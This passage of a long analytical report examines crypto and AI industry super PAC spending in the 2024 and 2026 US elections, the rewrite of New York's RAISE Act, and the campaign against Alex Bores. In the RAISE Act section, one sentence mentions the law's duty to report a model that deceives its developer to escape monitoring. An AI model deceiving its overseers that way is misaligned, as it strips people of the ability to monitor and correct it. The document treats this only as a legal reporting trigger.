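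The larger target that year was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had been wary of crypto since the collapse of FTX. Fairshake's network spent about $40 million supporting his Republican challenger, Bernie Moreno, and Brown lost. Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". But Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points and Brown lost by less than four, so the state's politics could explain the result without Fairshake's spending. Fairshake also spent $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, a New York Democrat who lost his primary that June, but pro-Israel groups had spent several times as much against him.

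Few of these advertisements were about crypto. Fortune (2024) noted that the industry's super PACs avoided the subject altogether in battleground races. Most voters do not choose a senator based on rules for crypto tokens, so Fairshake attacks opponents on whatever might hurt them, and politicians understand that the attacks are really about crypto. A Coinbase employee told the *New Yorker* that the point was "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection" (quoted in Transformer).

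The industry also shows politicians what it wants through Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that Coinbase launched in August 2023 and that grades candidates on their support for the industry. In May 2025 the group said it would count a procedural vote on the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin bill, as a "key vote" for its scorecard. The Nation (2025) interpreted this as a signal that campaign money would depend on the result. Stand With Crypto and Fairshake are separate organisations, but a senator who knows that Coinbase launched one and helps fund the other can easily connect the two.

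Other groups used these techniques before the crypto industry did. The National Rifle Association has graded candidates for decades, and since 2022 the super PAC of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had been running advertisements that seldom mentioned Israel. Rick Claypool, who studies corporate election spending at Public Citizen, acknowledged that crypto did not invent the strategy of rewarding friends and threatening critics, but argued that no industry had previously raised so much directly from corporations or used the money so openly as a threat.

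### How to win 91% of the time

According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake claimed a 91% win rate for 2024 and presented it as proof that "the voters last year were clear". A group can reach that figure by giving modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, without changing any result. On the night Bowman lost, half a dozen other candidates backed by Fairshake's network won uncompetitive primaries.

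Molly White's count for 2026 shows the arithmetic:

| Type of race | Races | Fairshake's side won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

If Fairshake had lost all 18 competitive races, it could still have claimed an 80% win rate. If it had instead backed another 74 sure winners, its rate would have risen to 95% without any change in its record in close races. But about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to the losing side, because it spent much more on a typical competitive race than on a safe one.

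Stand With Crypto chose its endorsements in a similar way. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that in 2024 forecasters gave 82% of its endorsed candidates at least a 75% chance of winning. Of the 39 candidates, 32 were already in office. The group also counted nearly 300 crypto supporters among the members elected to Congress that year. That figure helped the industry look dominant, but it includes many people who would have won, and probably held the same views, without the industry's spending.

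Gifts to safe candidates can still make allies more loyal and please party leaders. A member who wins by 30 points may sit on an important committee for twenty years, and her vote counts as much as that of someone who barely won. But a win rate that comes from backing safe candidates does not show that Fairshake can decide elections.

Fairshake also backed winners in close Senate races in 2024. It spent about $10 million each on two Democrats, Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan, who both later voted for the GENIUS Act. The spending helped Fairshake present itself as bipartisan, though neither result proves that the money was decisive.

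### What Leading the Future took over

Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in funding and promised to support candidates who agreed with its agenda and oppose those who did not. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, identified advocates of stricter regulation as the group's targets. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the founders had modelled the group on Fairshake.

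Josh Vlasto is the most direct personal link between Fairshake and Leading the Future. He was press secretary to Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to New York Governor Andrew Cuomo before becoming Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist. He kept speaking for Fairshake after he helped found Leading the Future, which he runs with Zac Moffatt, a co-founder of the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory.

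Several other people involved in AI and crypto politics have worked for the same firm, Targeted Victory, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Nathan Leamer, a former vice president there, runs Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future. Jill Barclay, the nonprofit's legal president, is a former managing director of the firm. She has also been treasurer of a group that funded attacks on politicians who seemed sceptical of crypto, reportedly with a16z's money. Josh Arnold, another former executive of the firm, joined a16z in 2025 and lobbies on AI. Logan Dobson ran the crypto group Stand With Crypto while he was a vice president of Targeted Victory.

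Besides sharing an employer, some of these people did the same job for some of the same donors. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Like Fairshake, the network has a committee for each party, with Think Big supporting Democrats and American Mission supporting Republicans.

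Build American AI also sent candidates a questionnaire about AI policy. Transformer suggested this might be a step towards grading them, as Stand With Crypto does. Unions, churches and business groups all send questionnaires, so sending one shows little by itself, but this one matters more because it came from people who had already worked alongside the crypto scorecard.

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was the most important newcomer. He had not been prominent in the crypto industry's campaigns, but he and his wife Anna became two of the network's largest donors. The AI search company Perplexity and the investor Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, also backed the launch, as did people with ties to both industries. Chris Lehane, who had directed much of Coinbase's political work before becoming OpenAI's head of global affairs, took part in early conversations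 about how the AI industry should influence policy. He had used the same methods before either job, when he ran the policy team at Airbnb. A former colleague there said of that work that "the goal was intimidation".

Ron Conway, an early investor in Google and Facebook and a major Democratic donor, took a less direct route. He had invested in at least ten crypto companies. He gave Fairshake $500,000 in December 2023, according to The Block's *Key Democratic patron Ron Conway departs from top crypto super PAC Fairshake* (2024). The following August, Fairshake's network announced it would spend $12 million to help Moreno defeat Brown. Nobody had warned Conway, who was due to meet Schumer the next day to discuss how Democrats viewed crypto. *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies* (Gerut, 2024) quotes his email to the other donors: "How shortsighted and stupid can you possibly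 be?" He told them he was finished with the group.

A year later Conway and a16z helped launch Leading the Future, with Vlasto as one of its leaders. Conway had investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, and had joined a16z in opposing SB 1047. His email to Fairshake's donors had complained about the choice of target and the lack of warning, but he evidently still supported the idea of an industry-funded super PAC.

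The Campaign Legal Center, a group that favours limits on political spending, put the AI industry's contributions to super PACs and nonprofits at more than $180 million in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). It concluded that the donors were "closely tracking" crypto's example. But unlike crypto's big donors, who had mostly funded one side of the argument, the AI industry funded both. The total includes money from Anthropic, much of it for Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safety rules.

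### Innovation Council Action

NBC News reported in October 2025 that the White House disliked that Leading the Future helped Democrats. A more partisan group, Innovation Council Action, appeared in late March 2026. It was led by Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, and planned to spend more than $100 million on the midterms. It would support candidates who favoured deregulation and oppose those who wanted stricter rules, according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*. Sacks welcomed the group in a statement.

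By June, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* had found no public record of federal election spending by the group or of donations from it to other committees. An officer of the group had closed a related committee, Innovation Council PAC, on 30 April. A promotional video it had posted on YouTube had 15 views. A spokesperson said that earlier reports about the group's plans were still accurate and that the spending was never tied to Innovation Council PAC. After the election, Transformer still could not find any spending by the group.

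On 6 November 2026, Hashim (2026) reported in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that a company filing in Utah listed three directors of Innovation Council Action. Two of them, Mark Woolway and Brian Murray, were respectively president and chief operating officer of Sacks's investment firm, Craft Ventures. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be a fundraiser who manages Vice President JD Vance's donor relations. Craft said that it was not a donor to the group or involved with it, and that employees may sit on nonprofit boards in their personal capacity.

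The filing shows that Sacks's colleagues help govern the group, but not that he directs or funds it. Nonprofits of this type do not have to name their donors. On social media, the group has repeated Sacks's warnings about regulatory capture, and in late October its director of government affairs registered as a lobbyist. It had not, however, spent the $100 million it announced for elections. The announcement can still frighten candidates who believe the money exists, but the effect presumably fades once reporters look for the money and cannot find it.

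### The 2026 results

Crypto's super PACs spent more than $170 million of roughly $260 million on the midterms, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. They did best in primaries, where turnout is low and voters cannot rely on party labels. Of the $48.5 million they put into competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million backed winners. One winner was Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican who later won Mitch McConnell's old Senate seat.

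They also lost some expensive primaries. They spent about $10 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic nomination for the Senate in Illinois, and ran smaller campaigns against La Shawn Ford in Illinois and Oliver Gilbert in Florida. All three won their primaries and were elected in November, so the industry now faces three new members of Congress it tried to defeat.

Its largest loss was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown ran again and won the special election for Vance's former seat. The crypto committees spent more than $40 million supporting the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and another $24 million opposing Brown. That was nearly five times what they spent on any other race. In Wisconsin, they spent almost $2 million to protect Bryan Steil, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, but he also lost his seat.

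Fairshake won one competitive general election out of four. It spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent in Nebraska, and helped Senator Pete Ricketts, a member of the Banking Committee, keep his seat. Osborn had spoken positively about crypto and had given Fairshake no obvious reason to oppose him. In Alabama, the industry helped elect the Democrat Shomari Figures in 2024, but two years later crypto committees spent more than $200,000 against him and for his opponent. Figures won anyway. The threat of election spending works best when politicians who support the industry are safe from it, and these two cases gave them some reason to doubt that they would be.

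Leading the Future was much more cautious in the general election than in the primaries. It and Public First together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores of New York. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis published by The Intercept five days before the vote, reported that AI groups then put only about 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. In all, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

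The biggest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican, Darline Graham, according to The Next Web, while White counts nearly $4.1 million in AI money behind her. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican House primary, but she lost in November to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis.

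Claypool told The Intercept that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The same day, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also thought the issue had helped Democrats. But a group that needs votes from both parties has another reason to avoid contested general elections. Control of Congress may depend on these races, so the group makes enemies among the leaders of one party each time it enters one. Conway had made much the same complaint about Ohio in 2024.

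Fairshake's spokesman told the newsletter *Crypto In America* that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in the midterms, "a roughly 92% success rate". The figure differs slightly from White's count but depends on safe seats in the same way. In Fairshake's defence, it wants a friendly Congress, not a record of upsets, and most of the people it supported will be there in January. That defence is less persuasive because Fairshake put about $64 million, well over a third of the industry's spending, into one race that it lost.

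Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First had an interest in this interpretation. The Next Web reported *Fortune*'s finding that most Republicans backed by either side of the AI dispute lost in the closest races, which counts against it. Voters who wanted to punish opponents of AI safety laws would have had no reason to reject the Republicans Public First preferred. A national swing to the Democrats explains both sets of losses more simply.

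Anyone who discounts Fairshake's defeat in 2026 because it was a good year for Democrats should also discount its victory over Brown in 2024, when Trump won Ohio easily. Tens of millions of dollars could not save Husted in a bad year for Republicans, and Brown might have lost in 2024 even without Fairshake's spending.

### Whether threats change votes in Congress

Election results only partly show how well a strategy works when it relies on candidates' fear of being opposed. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) addresses why interest groups seem to gain so much from small contributions. In 1998, for example, American sugar producers gained more than $1 billion from federal price supports and tariffs, while their political committees gave only $2.8 million over the two-year election cycle. The paper argues that much of a group's influence comes from money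 it threatens to give to a candidate's opponent and never has to spend.

In their model, the deciding voter chooses candidate A over candidate B if

*b* + *ε* + *W*(*τ*<sub>A</sub>) − *W*(*τ*<sub>B</sub>) + *m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub> > 0

Here *b* is the electorate's average lean towards A, and *ε* is a random change in opinion. Each candidate offers the interest group some amount of favourable policy, *τ*. Voters dislike such favours, so *W* falls as *τ* rises. The last two terms are the money spent for each candidate. Only the difference between them matters, so a dollar spent for one candidate cancels a dollar spent for the other.

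Suppose a group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 for her support, and would give her opponent $10,000 if she refused. Refusing would take her from $2,000 ahead to $10,000 behind, so supporting the group is worth $12,000 to her campaign. The weaker candidate receives nothing, but supporting the group is worth $8,000 to him because his opponent then gets $2,000 instead of the $10,000 she would get if he refused. The group has obtained $20,000 worth of support, but campaign records show only the $2,000 it gave.

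In the model, a group interested in a single policy gives mostly to sure winners, while a group that cares which party wins spends mostly on close races. Contributions in House elections from 1984 to 1990 fitted both predictions. Fairshake's spending in 74 safe races fits the first. Its spending in Ohio looks more like an attempt to win a seat, or a costly way of proving that its threats are real. Candidates in the model believe such threats without proof, but Fairshake had to convince politicians, which is probably why it attacked Porter and Brown.

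The committees in those data also faced legal limits on how much they could give. Chamon and Kaplan concluded that stricter limits always weaken an interest group's influence, because they make its threats smaller. Those limits do not apply to super PACs, which appeared in 2010, so a super PAC with $193 million in reserve can make a far larger threat than any committee could in the 1980s.

Evidence from votes is mixed. Chamon and Kaplan cite a 2003 review by Stephen Ansolabehere and two colleagues, which found that a large share of the many studies of contributions and votes in Congress showed no statistically significant effect. For crypto, the best evidence is in *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It examines how 212 House Democrats voted in 2025 on the GENIUS Act, which 102 House Democrats supported, and on the Clarity Act, which 78 supported. For each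 member, it adds crypto money received directly since the 2022 election cycle to outside spending in the member's favour, then subtracts outside spending against the member.

Each additional $1,000 received was associated with 0.2% higher odds of voting for the GENIUS Act. An extra $100,000 was associated with odds about a fifth higher, equivalent to raising an undecided member's chance of voting yes from 50% to roughly 55%. Four in five Democrats had received less than $100,000, and more than half had received under $10,000. The association was about half as large for the Clarity Act and fell just short of statistical significance. More conservative Democrats and those from districts with many high-income households were also more likely to vote yes. Members with many Hispanic constituents were too, perhaps because supporters had promised cheaper money transfers abroad.

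These figures cannot show that money changed anyone's vote, because crypto donors give to politicians who already agree with them. An earlier study by the same research group partly avoided that problem by following Democrats who had opposed the financial industry's position by voting for the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010. For each $100,000 they received from the industry, the odds that they later voted to weaken the law rose by 13.9%. However, donors may still have chosen the Democrats they expected to waver.

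Neither study measures threats well. A Democrat who supports a crypto bill because she remembers the industry's spending against Katie Porter may never have received industry money or been a target herself. In the crypto study, she would count as a yes vote without any money behind it, making money seem less important than it was. If a threat persuades legislators not to introduce a bill, there is no vote to study. And few politicians will admit they changed their position out of fear.

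Comparing votes before and after a famous attack is more informative, though still imperfect. In May 2024, two months after Porter's defeat and before Fairshake targeted Brown, 71 House Democrats voted for a bill much like the Clarity Act. In July 2025, after Brown had lost, 78 voted for the Clarity Act. His defeat seems to have changed few votes in the House, although its membership had also changed and some of the 71 may already have had Porter's defeat in mind. In a harder test, the Clarity Act failed to advance in the Senate in September 2026 because most Democrats opposed it, even though Fairshake had plenty of money and was already campaigning in Ohio, and the midterms were seven weeks away.

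White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from fear, and that lawmakers now have far less to be afraid of. Crypto's super PACs still have around $90 million, which is enough to ruin several House campaigns. The next votes on a crypto bill will test White's claim, particularly if Democrats who supported the GENIUS Act start voting against the industry. Even then, party leaders or the quality of the bill could explain the change.

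The method probably works less well for AI than for crypto. Few voters had strong views on crypto, so *W* in Chamon and Kaplan's model hardly fell as *τ* rose. With AI, *W* may fall a good deal. A Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, and Andrews could use Graham's association with them as an insult. Opposing data centers is different from supporting safety tests for frontier models, but a candidate who takes money from the AI industry may have to defend their position on both.

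Chamon and Kaplan's model also includes only one interest group. AI policy has two spending networks with opposite aims, so a legislator who expects an attack from Leading the Future can hope that Public First will pay to defend her. This weakens each network's threat but makes the dispute more expensive. The threat may be stronger in state politics, where most AI safety laws come from and campaigns cost far less than Senate races. Leading the Future chose a state legislator, Alex Bores, as its first target.

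## New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democrat with a master's degree in computer science, represents part of Manhattan's Upper East Side in the New York State Assembly. In 2025 he and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Bores entered the race for an open seat in Congress after both houses had passed the bill but before Governor Kathy Hochul had decided what to do with it. Opponents could therefore press Hochul to weaken the bill while also trying to defeat Bores in the race.

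### The bill that passed in June 2025

Gounardes introduced the first draft in March 2025 as the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act*. It provided for audit reports and special protections for employees of AI companies. According to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*, legislators removed both provisions before the final votes on 12 June, when the Senate passed the bill 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes argued that the danger was no longer hypothetical because OpenAI had found its latest model "on the cusp" of being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat.

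The version that passed, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. It set the same thresholds for a frontier model as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million. The definition also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, if the computing cost more than $5 million. A startup that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would still have been exempt, because its total spending would have been far below $100 million.

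The bill dealt with "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting, without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If someone else misused the model, the developer was responsible only if its actions were a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it.

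Before deploying a frontier model, a developer had to write a safety plan, publish it with trade secrets removed, and give state officials the fuller version on request. It had to keep records of its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The most demanding rule, which came from California's vetoed SB 1047, barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. "Deploying" included most uses of a model inside the company as well as its release. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation or impose fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

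The bill did not define "unreasonable risk" or authorize any agency to define it by rule. Courts would have worked out the meaning case by case, in lawsuits brought by the attorney general. Crypto companies had complained about the SEC setting standards through lawsuits in the same way. The complaint had some merit here, though the bill did specify in advance which disasters developers had to guard against.

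### What Hochul changed

Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, days after Donald Trump's executive order against state AI laws, as the National Law Review noted. She signed on condition that legislators rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the replacement, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which repealed the entire June text.

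Much of the new wording came from California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

| Subject | June 2025 bill | Final version | Closest source of the final wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Annual revenue over $500 million | California |
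| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | California |
| Safety plan | Publish it and put appropriate safeguards in place | Publish it and follow it | California |
| Unreasonably risky models | Developer may not deploy them | No ban | California |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt | Within 72 hours, but usually only if someone is hurt | California's definitions, New York's deadline |
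| Largest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | California for the first figure |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security officials | Attorney general and a new office that can write rules | New York |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | New York |

The most important change is that the final law drops the ban on risky models. Under the June bill, a developer that found its model could help someone start an epidemic would have had to fix it or withhold it. Under the final law, the developer can release the model if it publishes its assessment and follows its own plan, even if that plan is lenient. Dropping the ban also removed the main open-source objection, as SB 53 had done in California.

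The new definition of an incident also left a gap. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, the June bill would have required a report as soon as the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law requires one only if the theft leads to death or injury, when a warning is less useful. A developer must still report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

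In some respects the final law is stricter. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, and can be fined for breaking their own safety plans. The June bill exempted smaller developers of frontier models if they had spent less than $100 million. The final law requires them to publish basic information about each model and report serious incidents, although only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

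The RAISE Act differs most from California's law in creating a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must pay the office's costs and file a statement with it every two years naming their main owners. A developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing, but the law does not let the office reject a statement because it considers the model dangerous, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. The office can also write rules and require further reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, calls some of these provisions a "marked departure".

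Crypto companies already knew the department, which runs New York's virtual currency licence. The industry had long wanted an agency that writes rules before anyone sues, and the department's new office meets that demand. But it also gives officials the kind of discretion a16z had warned about in California. How much the law requires will depend partly on how officials use that discretion.

Hochul is the only person on record as having asked for the rewrite, but her memorandum does not show who wanted each clause. The parts that match California's law probably came from her side, since they address her complaint about vague duties. The 72-hour deadline was in the June bill, whereas California allows 15 days, so legislators probably insisted on keeping it. *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future,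 the super PAC network that a16z's founders helped fund, opposed the original bill but "acceded to" the modified one. It had good reason to accept the change, because a law that mostly copies California's requires little extra of a large developer and weakens the argument that states are creating a patchwork.

### The first target

In November 2025 the network named Bores as its first target because he had written the bill, and it spent its first $118,350 against him before the end of the year. By 19 February 2026 it had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

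Bores was running in New York's 12th congressional district, which covers midtown Manhattan and the Upper West and Upper East Sides. Jerry Nadler, who had been in Congress since 1992, was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the primary on 23 June would in effect choose his successor, and an argument for light regulation was unlikely to win many votes there. Leading the Future instead ran advertisements about Bores's former job at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration authorities use to find people to deport. Bores said he had left during Trump's first term because of that work. One of Leading the Future's own donors, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir and grown rich partly from it. Fairshake had similarly attacked Katie Porter on issues unrelated to cryptocurrency.

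Bores centred his campaign on the attack. He told Quartz in December that he did not mind having the network as an enemy if history proved him right. He warned that the spending would frighten other legislators out of regulating AI, and said that rich donors had promised $10 million to stop him because they were afraid of his law. Bores, a state assemblyman little known outside Manhattan, became nationally known as the candidate the AI industry wanted to beat.

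Bores then gained wealthy supporters too. In February, the Democratic arm of Public First, Leading the Future's Anthropic-backed rival, spent an initial $450,000 supporting him. Leading the Future changed its message in response. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, said that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funded were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Several other candidates repeated the accusation, including Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, who told Bores, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

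The order of events is evidence against the idea that Anthropic bought Bores's views. He had sponsored the RAISE Act almost a year before the first pro-Bores purchase, and Hochul had already signed it. Brad Carson, the former congressman who runs Public First, also said the group had raised $30 million from nonprofits before Anthropic gave it $20 million. But Schlossberg only had to make Bores's fight with technology billionaires look like a quarrel among the billionaires, which did not require proving corruption, and by June that description was partly true.

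### Money for and against

By the end of the race, groups supporting Bores had spent $19.4 million, and Think Big, Leading the Future's committee for Democratic races, had spent $8.15 million against him, according to Transformer figures quoted in The Verge Today. The Intercept's lower combined total of $21.3 million included only spending by Leading the Future and Public First. If both counts are right, Public First's network spent about $13 million supporting Bores, and other groups spent about $6 million.

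One of those other groups belonged to Chris Larsen, the Ripple co-founder whom the SEC sued in 2020. Larsen pledged about $3.5 million to support Bores. He told Brown and colleagues that his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. In fact, the threats came from Leading the Future, whose donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company. Larsen is also an investor in Anthropic, so he had both a financial and a political reason to take its side.

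People from the crypto industry's earlier fights were therefore on both sides, since Vlasto and a16z had both been part of Fairshake's campaigns. Yet the best-documented crypto money in the race, apart from a16z's, went to Bores, who wrote an AI safety law. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, mentions any spending by Fairshake itself.

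### Why Bores lost

Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, won the primary. With 87% of ballots counted, he had 40,106 votes (39.1%) and Bores had 35,822 (35%), according to The Forward's *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (2026). Schlossberg came a distant third. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was the favourite before the vote.

Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, which makes it hard to credit the network with his defeat. Larsen's statement suggests that much of their money would probably never have reached Bores if the network had left him alone. Its attacks gave him a cause, a national audience and about $11 million more in outside support than it spent against him. He might have lost by a wider margin without them.

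That comparison leaves out Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, who gave $10 million to support Lasher. With his money, outside spending against Bores or for Lasher came to about $18 million, nearly as much as the $19.4 million spent for Bores. If opposing dollars cancel out, as they do in Chamon and Kaplan's model, outside money gave neither man much of an advantage. But the model has only two candidates, and here an attack on Bores could also have sent votes to Schlossberg or someone else. Leading the Future had also begun months earlier, when voters knew less about Bores and an attack might have done more damage.

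Endorsements are a better explanation. Lasher had worked for Nadler, Bloomberg and Hochul, and all three supported him, along with much of the West Side's political establishment. Nadler had represented the Upper West Side for more than thirty years and wanted Lasher to succeed him. Bores had the support of Carolyn Maloney, who had represented much of the East Side until 2023, and of a coalition that ranged from pro-Israel moderates to progressive critics of Israel. Given her history with Lasher, Hochul may have endorsed him for reasons unrelated to the RAISE Act.

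Establishment support did not guarantee victory that night. Moore's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* reports that all three House candidates endorsed by the city's socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani, won contested primaries. Two beat sitting members of Congress, and the third beat the retiring member's chosen candidate. But Mamdani stayed out of the 12th district. Disagreement about Israel had helped his candidates elsewhere, but Lasher and Bores both called themselves pro-Israel and opposed its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Nadler's endorsement therefore had less competition than similar ones in neighbouring districts.

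The crowded field may also have mattered. About a quarter of voters chose neither of the two leaders, and they could not rank a second choice, so it is unclear which of the two they would have preferred. Schlossberg's attacks on Bores may have helped Lasher by reducing his need to attack Bores himself.

AI policy probably decided few votes. In a national survey of more than 6,000 people by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other. Manhattan voters who cared about AI rules had no strong reason to reject Lasher, who had supported the RAISE Act. "He's very good on AI issues too," Carson said before the vote. "We win either way." Carson was spending millions on the other candidate and had an interest in saying this, but Lasher's record supported it.

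Lasher's base and endorsements are enough to explain his four-point win, but the margin was small enough that Leading the Future may also have contributed. Bores would have been ahead in that count if about 2,150 of Lasher's voters had switched to him. The $8 million of advertising against Bores could plausibly have moved that many people, though the $19.4 million spent on his side could have moved as many toward him.

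### What the defeat did to the law

The primary could not change the RAISE Act. Hochul had signed the final version three months earlier, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before Lasher takes his seat in Congress. Opponents had already got most of what they wanted when the rewrite removed the ban on risky models and cut the fines. Those changes were worth more to AI developers than Bores's defeat, and there is no evidence that the threat against him produced them. Courts or Congress could still overturn the law, but that did not depend on Bores losing.

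The result also did not give the industry a friendlier member of Congress. In his victory speech, Lasher mentioned the two AI companies that had taken an interest in the race and told them, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". According to Rogelberg, he then promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. Bores's defeat is still a real loss to supporters of AI safety laws, because he would have brought more technical knowledge and a closer interest in frontier models, and few members of Congress could draft such a law themselves.

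Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that campaigns like those for and against Bores are partly signals to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning that it would target any politician who pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First was promising to defend those politicians. Both groups could claim some success. Bores lost, as Leading the Future had promised, and Public First had shown that it would spend money to defend an ally.

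The warning does not seem to have worked on candidates for Congress. The day after the primary, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who wanted AI safety rules as "far from silenced". By October, some general election candidates were competing to appear the stronger supporter of AI regulation, according to Matt Sledge in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). He linked this to public opinion turning against AI and data centers, which gave candidates a reason to take that position regardless of what had happened to Bores.

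State legislators may draw a different lesson, because those considering AI safety bills in small states cannot count on the help Bores received. He got $19.4 million in support because he was the first target, ran in a famous district, and had already passed a law. Kovacevich thought another battle like it was unlikely. In a small state, a few hundred thousand dollars in opposition spending could be enough to defeat a legislator.

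## Crypto donors and libertarians on the other side

Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple, took the AI safety side by paying for a campaign supporting Alex Bores. Five years earlier, another crypto founder had given tokens to a recipient that now campaigns for strict AI laws. Those tokens apparently raised several times what AI-focused super PACs spent on the 2026 elections.

### Buterin's dog coins

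Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the largest blockchain network after Bitcoin. Fortune (2021) reported that in August 2020 the anonymous creator of Shiba Inu, a joke token, sent Buterin half of all the coins and told buyers the token would survive as long as Buterin did not sell. The price soared the next spring. In May 2021 Buterin gave some of the coins to CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid fund, and some to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and destroyed most of the rest. FLI, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, organised an open letter in 2023 asking AI labs to pause training the most powerful models for six months.

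FLI's tokens were worth about $665 million on paper. That value was based on the price of the most recent trades, but selling a large share of the supply pushes the price down. News of the Indian gift alone cut the price by a third. Buterin later said he had expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million. It raised roughly $500 million, according to *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), an article on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC. Another MEXC article, *Shiba Inu sees $464M unwind after Buterin gift*, disputes this and says it was CryptoRelief that sold tokens, for $463.9 million. Buterin gave tokens to both, so both may have sold. If the $500 million figure is right, FLI got about three-quarters of the paper value.

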